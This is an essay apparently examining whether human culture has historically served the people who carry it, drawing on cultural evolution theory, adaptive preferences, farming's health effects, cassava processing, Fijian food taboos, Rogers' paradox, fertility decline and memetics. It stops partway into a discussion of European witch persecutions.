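# Was human culture ever aligned with human interests?

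## What it means for a culture to serve the people who carry it

Anthropologists commonly define culture broadly, as whatever people acquire from one another and not from their genes: beliefs, practices, values, skills and works of art. Scholars have long argued over whether a society's customs tend to benefit the people who live by them, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have recently taken up the argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they needed people to function, and that AI could remove this need. Their claim about the history of culture depends on historical evidence, regardless of what AI turns out to do.

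The 2025 paper claims that culture remained "somewhat aligned with human welfare" and offers two main mechanisms. Ideas that helped people, such as recipes, crafts, money and ways of settling quarrels, often spread further because they strengthened the communities that held them. Harmful ideas also spread, but a custom that badly weakened its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. This sets a survival bound, a limit on how much damage an idea can do before no one is left to pass it on. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) calls this limit a floor. The 2025 paper adds that people can also steer culture deliberately, through schooling, criticism and the promotion of chosen values.

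Kulveit and colleagues make a limited claim. They grant that harmful ideologies and social structures have regularly persisted and grown, they list murder, suicide and genocide among the things ideologies have driven people to do, and they call the protection "far from perfect". A list of cruel customs therefore does not refute them. Contrary evidence would have to show that ruinous customs lasted for many generations, or that the usefulness of an idea has little to do with whether it spreads. The survival bound also allows a community to outlast its rivals while most of its members are hungry or afraid. Kulveit and colleagues do go further in one sentence, where they write that even persistent harmful patterns usually survive by "providing some countervailing benefits". Anthropologists have argued for decades over whether that is true of most harmful customs.

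### Variation, selection and transmission

Anything evolves if it comes in different versions, some versions do better than others, and the versions pass on their features with reasonable fidelity. Kulveit illustrates this with Black Forest cake, which cooks make in many ways. Some recipes taste better, some suit the local ingredients, and some now spread because the cake photographs well. Each recipe is a cultural variant, one version of a practice competing with others for adoption, and each cook who knows it and can teach it is a carrier. A recipe's cultural fitness is its success in getting passed on, regardless of how it affects the cook.

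Human carriers also limit which recipes can exist. No cake recipe is millions of words long, because nobody could remember or teach it, and none kills the cook. Kulveit argues that people overlook such limits because they have never seen culture without them.

How a cultural variant spreads matters a great deal for whether it benefits its carriers. In vertical transmission, parents pass culture to their children. In horizontal transmission, culture passes between other people, such as friends, teachers and pupils, or preachers and converts. A custom that passes only from parent to child needs its carriers to have children who survive, so what helps it spread overlaps with what is good for them at least to that extent. A custom that wins converts can also spread without relying on its carriers' children.

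Suppose that each carrier of a custom passes it, over a lifetime, to *v* children (counting half of each child to each parent) and to *h* other people. The number of carriers grows from one generation to the next when *v* + *h* is greater than 1. A harmful custom that cuts *v* from 1 to 0.5 still spreads as long as *h* stays above 0.5, which means that two carriers between them win more than one convert. In an isolated community where everyone already holds the custom, no one is left to convert, so *h* falls to zero and the carriers dwindle along with the population. The survival bound is therefore tighter for a closed community than for an idea that can keep reaching new people.

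### Standards of benefit, and whose benefit

A culture is aligned if it tends to serve its carriers' interests, but this definition means little until someone specifies those interests. Five standards recur in the literature.

| Standard | A custom serves its carriers if | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive success | they leave more surviving descendants with it than without it | births, deaths, population size |
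| Satisfied preferences | they get more of what they want | choices, votes, surveys |
| Felt wellbeing | their lives feel better to them | reports of mood and satisfaction |
| Objective goods | they have more health, safety, freedom or other goods on a stated list | a separate measure for each good |
| Reflective endorsement | they would keep it after learning about the alternatives | the judgment of people who have lived both ways |

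Biologists call a custom maladaptive if it lowers survival or reproduction, but such a custom need not make anyone's life worse. The anthropologist Richard Shweder (2000) presses this point in *Moral Maps, "First World" Conceits, and the New Evangelists*, asking how anyone who measures success by the quantity of life should judge the birth control pill and the smaller families of rich countries. By that measure they are a decline, though few of the people who chose small families would agree.

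Kulveit and colleagues use more than one standard. They define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively, and set aside whether the system is just. When they discuss culture, they write mostly about welfare and flourishing. Yet the mechanism they describe, competition among communities, favors survival and strength. They connect survival to welfare by comparing cultures to animals. Natural selection does not act on an animal's welfare directly, but an animal that breeds successfully is usually well fed, healthy and free of severe distress. The comparison makes some link between survival and welfare plausible, but gives no reason to expect a close one.

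It is also unclear who has to benefit. Sending young men to war may help a group absorb its neighbours, but it harms the men who die. Rulers can enforce a custom that benefits hardly any ordinary people. A way of ploughing may feed one generation well but leave its grandchildren with exhausted soil. Interests can also conflict within a household. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker in India whose employers paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did the housework. These arrangements served her employer and husband at her expense, which we would overlook if we asked only whether the community benefited.

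### Preferences that culture has formed

Jayamma took the wages and the housework to be the way things were, and she did not protest. This makes her a hard case for anyone who judges a culture by whether people get what they want.

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the problem its standard form in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). In La Fontaine's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes declares them too green to eat. If only satisfied wants count, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm, since it does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because it was convinced it could not have them. Elster calls wants that people have fitted to what is possible for them adaptive preferences, and argues that one can hardly justify an arrangement by citing the preferences it produced.

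Elster objects to only some changes of mind. On Nussbaum's account of his view, adaptive preferences arise through a causal process that people neither control nor notice, and they tend to reverse when circumstances do. For example, a person prefers the city while living there and the country after moving to the country. Preferences that come from learning and experience are harder to undo. For Elster, a person's wants are autonomous only if that person was free to do otherwise.

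Nussbaum thinks Elster has found a real problem but defined it wrongly. Children who wish to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off for it. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she adjusted her ambition to what she could actually do. Both cases fit the pattern of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but neither calls for pity. She argues that the serf who has stopped hoping for political equality is different because he has given up something people have a right to. Telling harmless adaptation from harmful requires an account of which goods are central to a human life, and studying how a desire arose can't provide one.

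She prefers the treatment by the economist Amartya Sen, which also covers people who never formed the desire. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey of an area near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in India were, as a group, especially deprived of food and care. The women surveyed were not medically examined, so the comparison relies on what is known about widows in general and cannot show how far each of them misjudged her own health. Still, if people report their health accurately, it is hard to explain why widows reported so much less ill health than widowers, when the opposite would be expected. The evidence also counts against using happiness, as well as preferences, to measure wellbeing. Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive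 preferences* notes that writers often cite adaptation as a reason to reject the happiness measure.

Nussbaum also rejects setting people's own views aside altogether. She places herself between "subjective welfarism", which gives every existing preference equal standing, and "platonism", which gives actual preferences no standing. Her example is severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their condition and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. They were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

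A critic can object that the programme merely replaced one set of cultural influences with another, and a defender of preferences can reply that the women had always wanted to be healthy and lacked only the information. The best answer to the first objection is that the women had lived both ways and preferred how they lived after the programme. John Stuart Mill relied on the same test when he argued that people who have known both liberty and its absence choose liberty. The test works for clean water, but it works less well for a religion or an ideal of honour, because converts in both directions often say that they now see the truth.

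Kulveit and colleagues recognise the difficulty in a footnote, writing that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier peoples. They answer that one can still study how cultural patterns affect welfare. That is reasonable, but a culture that taught people to want exactly what it gave them would be perfectly aligned by the paper's own definition, the satisfaction of what people want. Anyone who criticises such a culture has to appeal to health, freedom, felt experience or considered judgment, and defend that choice.

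### Whether old customs deserve the benefit of the doubt

Many twentieth-century anthropologists avoided the choice by assuming that a custom which had lasted must be doing some good. Robert Edgerton, an anthropologist at the University of California, attacked that assumption in his book *Sick Societies* (1992) and again in a later essay, *Traditional Beliefs and Practices* (2000). In the essay he quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that even a bizarre custom will make "adaptive sense" once one understands it, and the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who thought societies consisted largely or exclusively of adaptive traits. Edgerton went through ethnographies chosen more or less at random and found that no more than a handful considered whether any belief or practice did harm. Researchers had explained even severe genital mutilation by its social or psychological benefits.

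Such explanations belong to functionalism, which accounts for a custom by what it contributes to the society. Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton gave a classic one for belief in witches among the Navaho. They acknowledged that the belief caused fear and violence and that innocent people suffered for it. But they argued that it also held the society together by letting people direct at witches the hostility they felt towards friends and relatives, and by keeping the rich and ceremonially powerful from gaining too much power. Edgerton does not deny these effects, but objects that Kluckhohn and Leighton never asked why the Navaho needed witches to achieve them when other societies had solved the same problems with less suffering. Functionalists had generally shown only that a custom was better than nothing, and it could still be much worse than an available alternative.

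Edgerton attributes the persistence of bad customs mostly to the limits of human judgment. People are poor at estimating unfamiliar risks and hold on to opinions against the evidence. Some dangers, such as soil erosion, grow too slowly for anyone to notice in time, and people lived with malaria for millennia before they learned that mosquitoes carry it. The Lele of Zaire, surrounded by life-threatening diseases, worried chiefly about bronchitis, infertility and lightning. Even when people see a problem, those who gain from the existing arrangement may refuse to give it up. On this account, customs persist because they work well enough that nobody feels a pressing need to change them.

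People do sometimes reform their culture deliberately. Hawaiian priests and aristocrats abolished their system of food taboos. A prophet named Matui gave the Sebei of Uganda a ritual in which the men of a parish swore together not to commit certain acts, which probably reduced violence between clans. These cases support Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that people can steer their own culture, though Edgerton thinks such reforms were rare.

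Edgerton's evidence establishes less than the title of his book suggests. Bertonneau (2009), in *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited*, quotes the three conditions under which Edgerton would call a belief or institution maladaptive: a population or its culture fails to survive because of it; so many members are dissatisfied with it that the society itself is in danger; or it damages people's health so badly that they cannot meet their own needs or keep their society going. This definition is broader than the biologist's but still strict, and a custom that made everyone moderately miserable for a thousand years would not meet it. Edgerton also admits that nobody knows how often harmful traits occurred in small societies, because ethnographers so seldom looked for them. He does establish that survival alone is poor evidence of benefit. He concludes that a traditional practice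 may lie anywhere on a range from useful to harmful, and may help some members of a society while hurting others. This is consistent with the survival bound, but it undermines the presumption that a lasting harmful custom must have some compensating benefit.

Relativists object to outsiders judging whether a culture serves its people. In the strict form of relativism that Edgerton describes, outsiders have no scientific basis for evaluating a practice except as the people of that society evaluate it. That standard still allows some criticism of tradition, because Edgerton, as Kirkus Reviews' *Sick Societies* notes, found members of small societies who disliked their own customs.

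Shweder takes a subtler position, which he calls pluralism: there are many universal values, but they conflict, and no tradition can honour them all at once. Any ranking of cultures therefore depends on which value the judge picks. The United States ranks ahead of Africa and India on a child's chance of surviving the first nine months after birth, but behind them if the count starts at conception, because abortion is more common in the United States. Longer lives also bring more chronic illness and so, Shweder argues, more total pain.

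Shweder and Edgerton agree more than their tone implies. Shweder accepts that once people have named a good, they can judge objectively whether a society has more or less of it. His argument rules out a single overall score for a culture, but it is compatible with finding that a particular custom shortened lives or left people hungry.

### Farming judged by each standard

The adoption of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, shows how much the standards can differ. It was a cultural change, since people learn to sow and herd from one another, and very few others have spread as widely.

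Farming was very successful when measured by reproduction. Settled life shortens the interval between births, and *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* links these shorter intervals to population growth in India. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, also found that the population grew when farming arrived, but that early farmers had smaller bodies.

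Health, which would appear on almost any list of objective goods, points the other way. Adult height roughly reflects health in childhood, because malnutrition and disease slow growth. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, showed that people became shorter with the change to farming. The fall was unusually steep in South Asia, about 9 cm for men according to an estimate in *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*, though the skeletons are unevenly spread over place and time. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth was impaired among early farmers and recovered gradually over some 6,000 years. *Evolution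 of Lactase Persistence* gives the likely causes as a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and the infections that come with settled life.

Researchers dispute how much of this to attribute to worse health. Height held steady or rose in some regions, and several of the more complicated cases involve wet rice, which yields more food. A bigger problem is that migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so the earlier and later skeletons there come partly from different populations, and some early farmers were short because their ancestors were. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict height and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that predicted height dropped sharply when agriculture arrived.

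*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate the two causes by comparing the heights that genes predicted for 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their bones showed. After accounting for genes, the first farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than earlier people, and the shortfall shrank through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. Adjusting for broader ancestry as well narrowed the gap to about 2.8 cm, which was no longer statistically significant. Stunted growth is still the likelier explanation, particularly given the evidence from other continents, but the size of the effect in Europe is uncertain.

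Early farmers' small stature is also open to interpretation. The central Mediterranean study suggests that their bodies may have diverted energy from growth to fighting infection or to bearing more children. If it went to bearing more children, energy that would have made people taller helped the population grow instead, and their short stature counts as a success by one standard and a harm by another.

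We can learn much less from the remaining standards. Bones don't show how people felt. Each step towards farming may well have looked attractive to the people who took it, since a sown field offered more food from the same ground. But once their numbers had grown beyond what hunting and gathering could feed, their descendants could not go back. If those descendants were content with farming, it would be hard to tell whether they had, like Elster's fox, only adjusted their preferences to what was within reach. Hardly anyone could compare the two lives and give a considered judgement. People today might endorse the change because of everything that followed from it, but they did not live through it. Any losses fell on the early farmers, including more frequent pregnancies for the women, while the gains went to larger communities and distant descendants.

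Farming fits Kulveit and colleagues' first mechanism well because it spread along with the communities it enlarged. They say useful ideas promote the "survival and flourishing" of those communities, but for several thousand years farming seems to have helped communities survive much more than it helped them flourish.

Theories of why customs spread give different reasons why a custom might harm the people who follow it. If culture is an adaptation, the ability to learn from others evolved because it usually helped people survive and reproduce, and harmful customs are errors of a generally useful system. If ideas are replicators, selected like genes for how well they spread, a custom can spread by leading people to act against their own interests. If people choose their culture as they choose tools, customs last because individuals find them useful or appealing, and harm comes mainly from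 bad information or a lack of alternatives. If customs spread because they strengthen groups or rulers, they may harm the individuals who follow them.

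## The view that culture is adaptive, and the harmful customs it predicts

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and later Joseph Henrich, have made the most developed case that culture is an adaptation. Boyd and Richerson have also argued since the 1980s that learning from others is usually useful but leads people to adopt some customs that reduce their number of children. Their theory partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, because it gives reasons to expect culture to be useful overall, with regular exceptions.

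### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

Many animals learn from one another, but few build on what they learn. In an interview, Walker's *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Boyd gives the example of a colony of captive macaques near Zurich. One monkey discovered how to drag crab apples into the cage with a stick. The others became very interested in sticks, but none learned the trick. People can copy the details of what someone else has done, so the next person can improve on it, perhaps by turning the stick into a rake. Over many generations, a community builds up skills that no individual, however intelligent, could devise in a lifetime. Researchers call this cumulative cultural evolution, and the handbook chapter *Cultural Evolution* (2015) treats it as the threshold for a truly cultural species.

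Learners can also be selective. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, distinguishes three biases in what people copy. They may judge an idea on its apparent merits, follow people who are successful or respected, or go along with the majority. Following the successful or the majority takes little effort, because the learner does not have to understand why a practice works. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, describe a sensible strategy in which children learn first from their families, who are close at hand and have reason to help, and later update what they learned by copying the most skilled and respected people around them. If enough learners do this in every generation, useful practices spread even when nobody can explain them. Native American cooks, for instance, prepared maize with lye, ash or lime, which releases the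 vitamin niacin. People who live mainly on untreated maize risk pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency.

Henrich's best-known example is cassava, a root crop that many Amazonian peoples live on. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to cause immediate sickness, and smaller doses over years can cause goitre and nerve damage. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon mainly grow toxic varieties although they have safer ones. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (Wilson and Dufour, 2017) gives higher yields as the probable reason, although the women who choose among the varieties think mostly about the food they want to make.

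Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day making the roots safe. Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it kept falling until a negligible amount remained. Boiling removes the bitterness and most of the poison, and leaving the cassava to stand for a few days removes the rest. Henrich argues that a woman who relied on her own experience would stop after boiling. The remaining cyanide does its damage slowly, and she would probably never have seen a case of poisoning, because the traditional process prevents it. The last step is causally opaque, meaning that the people who perform it cannot easily tell what it is for, as the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* explains. Henrich concludes that people have often done better by trusting tradition over their own judgment.

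In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin offer a simpler explanation for the last step, which is that the Tukanoans prefer the result. Dufour told them that the delay gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that it takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have learned to like the taste because their mothers made bread that way, and they suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. A reader of their article raised a case that favours Henrich. In 1981 the physician Hans Rosling investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique among farmers who had sold their processed cassava and eaten raw roots out of hunger. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, yet nobody had heard of anyone being ill from it. Mercier replied that raw cassava causes acute symptoms,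 so people could plausibly have learned the reason for the rule.

Both sides agree that the whole procedure protects the people who follow it, but they disagree about why it lasts. The answer affects how far one can generalise from this case. If people let cassava stand because they like sour bread, their protection from the remaining cyanide is a lucky side effect, and they might have adopted a harmful step if it had made the bread taste as good.

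### Food taboos in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich studied a custom whose benefits they could partly measure. In three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, people get most of their protein from reef fish, some of which carry ciguatera toxins. Poisoning can cause months of illness and occasionally death, and the toxins can harm a fetus or reach an infant through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent remembered having fish poisoning at least once.

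The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. More than 87 per cent of the 70 women who answered about pregnancy named each of the toxic kinds on the list (rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle), and no other food was named nearly as often. Among the 61 women asked about breastfeeding, far fewer named shark or turtle, the less toxic of these kinds, perhaps because nursing mothers need more food.

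To see whether the taboos worked, Henrich and Henrich collected reproductive histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared each woman's poisonings at different times of her life.

| Period | Average poisonings per woman per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Pregnancy | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

They put the reduction at 30 per cent in pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. The pregnancy figure corresponds to the last 28 weeks, which make a fairer comparison because many women feel too sick to eat any fish in the first three months.

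The study relied on memory, and nearly every woman kept the main taboos, so the study had no comparison group of women who ignored them. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that other changes during pregnancy and breastfeeding could have reduced poisoning, though nursing women reported craving fish and still had the lowest poisoning rate. The close match between the taboos and the toxic species is better evidence that the custom is useful than the drop in poisonings is.

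The way women learned the taboos also fits the theory. Most of the 44 women asked had learned from a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders, nearly a quarter mentioned "wise women" known for their skill in medicine and childcare, and fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. But the purpose of the taboos may be easier to see than that of the last step in preparing cassava. Informants in *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji*, a study covering other parts of the country, could name the dangerous species and sometimes the reefs and seasons in which to avoid them. People who know that much could have deliberately worked out a rule for pregnant women.

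Some women also avoided harmless food. Between about 13 and 37 per cent reported pregnancy taboos on foods such as octopus, pork or freshwater eel. Villagers see freshwater eels as similar to morays, and Henrich and Henrich suggest that women who had received unclear advice extended the taboo from one to the other. In support of this, women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the majority about the other foods 87 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the other women. Some taboos elsewhere have no known benefit. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, a study of pregnant women in South Africa's Eastern Cape, reports that women avoided fish, potatoes and peaches, among other foods, with no established link to the harms they feared. Henrich and Henrich went to Fiji suspecting that fish poisoning was a serious threat there, so their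 findings cannot be used to estimate what share of the world's food taboos do any good.

### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that natural selection can produce a capacity for culture without culture raising average fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. Rogers imagined a species, the "snerdwump", living in an environment that occasionally changes. Some snerdwumps learn by trial and error, and the rest copy a random member of the previous generation.

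Let *w* be the fitness of a snerdwump that merely guesses, *b* the gain from behaviour that suits the current environment, and *c* the cost of discovering that behaviour by trial and error. Let *q* be the chance that copied behaviour still works. In a slightly simplified version of Rogers' model, the two types then have these fitnesses:

- Individual learners: *w* + *b* − *c*
- Copiers: *w* + *bq*

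Suppose that *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, and that the environment has a one in ten chance of changing in each generation. When copiers are rare, almost everyone they copy has recently learned at first hand, so *q* is about 0.9. Copiers have a fitness of *w* + 0.9, compared with *w* + 0.7 for individual learners, and they leave more offspring. As their numbers grow, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older, and *q* falls. Copiers stop spreading once both types do equally well:

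*w* + *bq* = *w* + *b* − *c*, so *q* = 1 − *c*/*b* = 0.7

With these numbers, about 74 per cent of the population are copiers at that point. Everyone's fitness averages *w* + 0.7, the same as before anyone copied. The copiers avoid the loss of fitness that comes with learning, but there are now too few learners to keep everyone's information up to date. This result became known as Rogers' paradox. The programming tutorial *Model 18* reproduces it in a simulation and shows that it disappears if the environment never changes, because old information stays good.

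Rogers also calculated that behaviour would fit the environment worst where trial and error is hard and copying is easy, which is where people rely most on tradition. For 90 per cent of a population to copy while behaviour still closely matched conditions (a correlation of 0.9), the environment could change only about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

He still thought human culture was plainly adaptive, as most of his colleagues did, and he wanted to know why. His snerdwumps copy at random, have no preference for useful behaviour, never improve what they copy, and cannot switch to trial and error when copying serves them badly. Any of these limits might explain the difference between snerdwumps and humans. He also warned that the model suits techniques such as farming better than social behaviour, whose benefits depend on what other people do.

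### Testing what one copies

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, let individuals combine copying with trial and error. A critical learner copies first, tests the result, and turns to trial and error only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. If testing is accurate and doesn't reduce fitness, and trial and error always succeeds, the critical learner's fitness is *w* + *b* − (1 − *q*)*c*, because only those whose copying failed lose *c* through trial and error. At Rogers' balance of *q* = 0.7, a lone critical learner has a fitness of *w* + 0.91 while everyone else has *w* + 0.7. Once everyone learns critically, each generation ends up with behaviour that works, *q* rises to 0.9, and average fitness reaches *w* + 0.97. Enquist and colleagues found that in their own model, which allows both kinds of learning to fail, critical learning always beats pure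 copying and usually beats pure trial and error. Other strategies could still replace it if copying were very inaccurate or reduced fitness much more than individual learning does, or if the environment changed too often.

Cumulative culture raises average fitness further. In Rogers' model, copied information only loses value with age, but people also add to what they inherit. For example, a fishing technique built up over centuries might be worth 3 units of fitness, when the best anyone could invent alone is worth 1. If the technique has a 70 per cent chance of still working, someone who copies it has an expected fitness of *w* + 2.1, while a lone learner gets *w* + 0.7.

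Together these additions make a good case that culture has usually helped people survive, but they are in tension. Critical learning requires people to notice when a practice fails, while Henrich's argument is about practices whose effects nobody can see. A cook can taste the bitterness of badly prepared cassava, but she cannot test whether it will give her goitre in twenty years. Where feedback is slow or confusing, people have to copy practices they cannot check, which brings back Rogers' problem.

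People may also carry old customs into new conditions. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, propose that migration and social upheaval repeatedly left societies with traits unsuited to their surroundings, and that adaptation, borrowing and selection then reshaped those traits. Using folklore, music, visual imagery and survey measures of values, they found support for their prediction that societies differ more in culture when their ancestors lived in more different environments. This is evidence that cultures adjust to local conditions, but it does not measure how much people suffered from ill-fitting customs before those customs changed.

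### Why a useful habit of copying spreads harmful customs

Boyd and Richerson's costly information hypothesis explains many harmful customs as by-products of trusting others readily, a habit that is beneficial on average. Testing every belief would take more time than anyone has, and testing some would be dangerous. Natural selection can therefore favour people who trust others readily, provided that the mistakes they pick up do less harm than checking would.

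Copying successful people is especially prone to error because it is hard to tell which of their habits made them successful. Richerson and Boyd's book *Not by Genes Alone* (2004), quoted in the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, describes an experiment on attitudes to student activism in which people moved towards the opinion of an expert on the Ming dynasty as readily as towards the opinion of an expert on activism. Richerson and Boyd add that admiration can reinforce itself and exaggerate a prestigious habit, much as peahens' preferences may have exaggerated the peacock's tail.

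Horizontal transmission gives harmful customs another way to spread. Suppose that a rare value, such as devotion to a career, leads its carriers to have 20 per cent fewer children but doubles their odds of becoming teachers. Let *a* be the share of cultural transmission that comes from teachers, with the rest coming from parents. While the value is rare, its frequency is multiplied in each generation by:

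0.8(1 − *a*) + 2*a* = 0.8 + 1.2*a*

This is greater than 1 when *a* is greater than one sixth. If teachers supply a tenth of transmission, the value shrinks by 8 per cent a generation, and if they supply half, it grows by 40 per cent. Its advantage weakens as it spreads, because more carriers compete for the same teaching posts. If teachers supply a quarter of transmission, the value levels off when half the population hold it. It can spread to everyone only if teachers supply more than a third. The value can spread without anyone being foolish or deceived, because pupils learn from their teachers, who disproportionately have few children.

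### The fall in fertility

Richerson and Boyd apply this reasoning to the decline in family size over the past two centuries. Modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals, and people who postpone children to study and build a career have an advantage in competing for those positions. Others imitate those who succeed, adopting their values and having small families too. The Amish and Hutterites, Anabaptist communities in North America, have kept large families despite considerable wealth. Richerson and Boyd think these communities' religious customs shield them from outside influence.

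As Colleran reports, Lesley Newson and colleagues argue that relatives encourage childbearing slightly more than other people do. When people move away from their relatives for school or work, they hear less of this encouragement, and the norm of having a large family can gradually weaken.

Economic explanations start from the cost of children. Parents in a modern economy gain more by educating each child well, and women with better-paid work give up more income when they leave it to raise a family. Some evolutionary researchers have added that a few well-equipped children might eventually produce more descendants than many poorly equipped ones. Colleran finds no evidence that small families make up the difference in later generations, which counts against the idea that low fertility increases reproductive success in the long run. But the economic explanation works just as well if parents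 want comfort, income or accomplished children for their own sake. Low fertility would then be maladaptive but still in the parents' interests.

The cultural and economic accounts are hard to separate because both predict that educated people will have smaller families. If a woman's family size also depends on her neighbours, even after accounting for her own circumstances, copying is the better explanation. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, looked for this effect in 22 high-fertility communities in Poland. As average education in a community rose, fertility converged on a smaller family size in a way that neither individual characteristics nor the level of economic modernization predicted. The result favours social influence, though Colleran cautions in a later review that average education can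 also stand in for unmeasured economic differences between places.

Colleran points out that models of cultural transmission also have a gap, because they typically assume that high-status people already have fewer children without explaining why. Richerson and Boyd's explanation, that children interfere with the pursuit of status, is partly economic. *Effects of family planning on fertility behaviour across the demographic transition*, a study of Maya women in Mexico, notes that researchers still disagree over whether culture and economics are rival causes or work together. The evidence so far fits a combination in which economic change gave influential people reasons to have fewer children, and people whose circumstances had changed less copied them.

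Low fertility may eventually limit itself. Colleran describes a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which families that favour many children come to dominate the population if children reliably adopt their parents' preferences. Small families persist only if new ways of life that favour them keep appearing and enough children depart from their parents' preferences. The survival bound would then act over many generations, and a society could postpone it by continuing to invent attractive alternatives to parenthood, as long as there were people left to adopt them.

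## The view that ideas spread for their own benefit, and the reply that people choose them

Boyd and Richerson treat harmful customs as a side effect of learning from others, an ability that usually helps people. More unsettling, a custom might spread widely without being good for anyone. In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) argued that natural selection requires only replicators, things that get copied with occasional changes, some of which make further copying more likely. Genes fit this description, and Dawkins thought that tunes, catchphrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots do too. He called these cultural replicators memes, and the study of culture in these terms became known as memetics.

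When Dawkins explained an idea's success by its psychological appeal, some of his colleagues still wanted to know why natural selection had produced brains that found the idea appealing, which would bring the explanation back to genes. Dawkins agreed that human brains have their tastes for genetic reasons. But he replied that once brains can imitate, ideas begin to evolve by a faster process of their own, and the results need not help anyone's genes.

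The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks who benefits from a custom. It might serve the individuals who follow it, their group, their rulers, or none of them. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *'Viral' Hunts?*, quote Dawkins's suggestion that a trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself". This means only that the trait has effects that make it more common. Dawkins warns that talk of selfish memes, like talk of selfish genes, is a figure of speech.

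Memeticists do not claim that most ideas are harmful. Dennett compares them to the microbes in a human body, most of which are harmless and some of which people need to survive. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, whose book *The Meme Machine* (1999) did much to popularise the theory, agrees. In *Gene and Meme* (2024), she explains that memes can help people, harm them or make no difference, and that being helpful is only one reason they get copied. Useful knowledge, such as how to prepare cassava, therefore poses no problem for memetics.

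Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, explained when harmful ideas should spread. A parasite needs surroundings that copy information accurately and then act on it, as cells do with DNA and computers do with programs. Human minds do this less reliably, but well enough for local accents to last for generations and for yo-yo crazes to spread through a school. Dawkins's main example was religious faith. Blackmore once shared this view of faith but later gave it up. Dawkins added that a computer virus that immediately wrecks every machine it infects will not spread far, whereas one that delays its damage can be as destructive as you like. Similarly, the survival bound limits only the harm an idea does before its carriers have passed it on.

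Dawkins made a large exception for scientific ideas, which he thought spread as good computer programs do, because people try them and recommend them. If so, memeticists need a way to tell which ideas people have adopted on their merits. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) take up a challenge from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who asked how a cultural item could acquire a purpose that conflicts with the purposes of the people who use it. They reject the view that all culture consists of selfish agents. They reserve the term "parasite" for certain systems of false belief, and do not apply it to a custom merely because it is biologically maladaptive. Their test case is the European belief in witches.

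### The witch persecutions

Historians estimate that European courts tried 100,000 to 110,000 people for witchcraft between about 1400 and 1750 and executed around half of them (Leeson and Russ 2017, *Witch Trials*). Belief in harmful magic was much older, but a new cluster of ideas came together in the western Alps in the fifteenth century. The anthropologist Marvin Harris understandably thought the resulting system was too well designed to be an accident.

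| Belief or practice | Effect on the persecutions |
|---|---|
| Witches make a pact with the Devil, who gives them power to cause disease, kill livestock and ruin harvests | Many kinds of misfortune could start a case |
| Witches meet at gatherings called sabbats | Every suspect must know other witches and could name them |
| Witches fly to distant sabbats | Suspects could name people in other towns |
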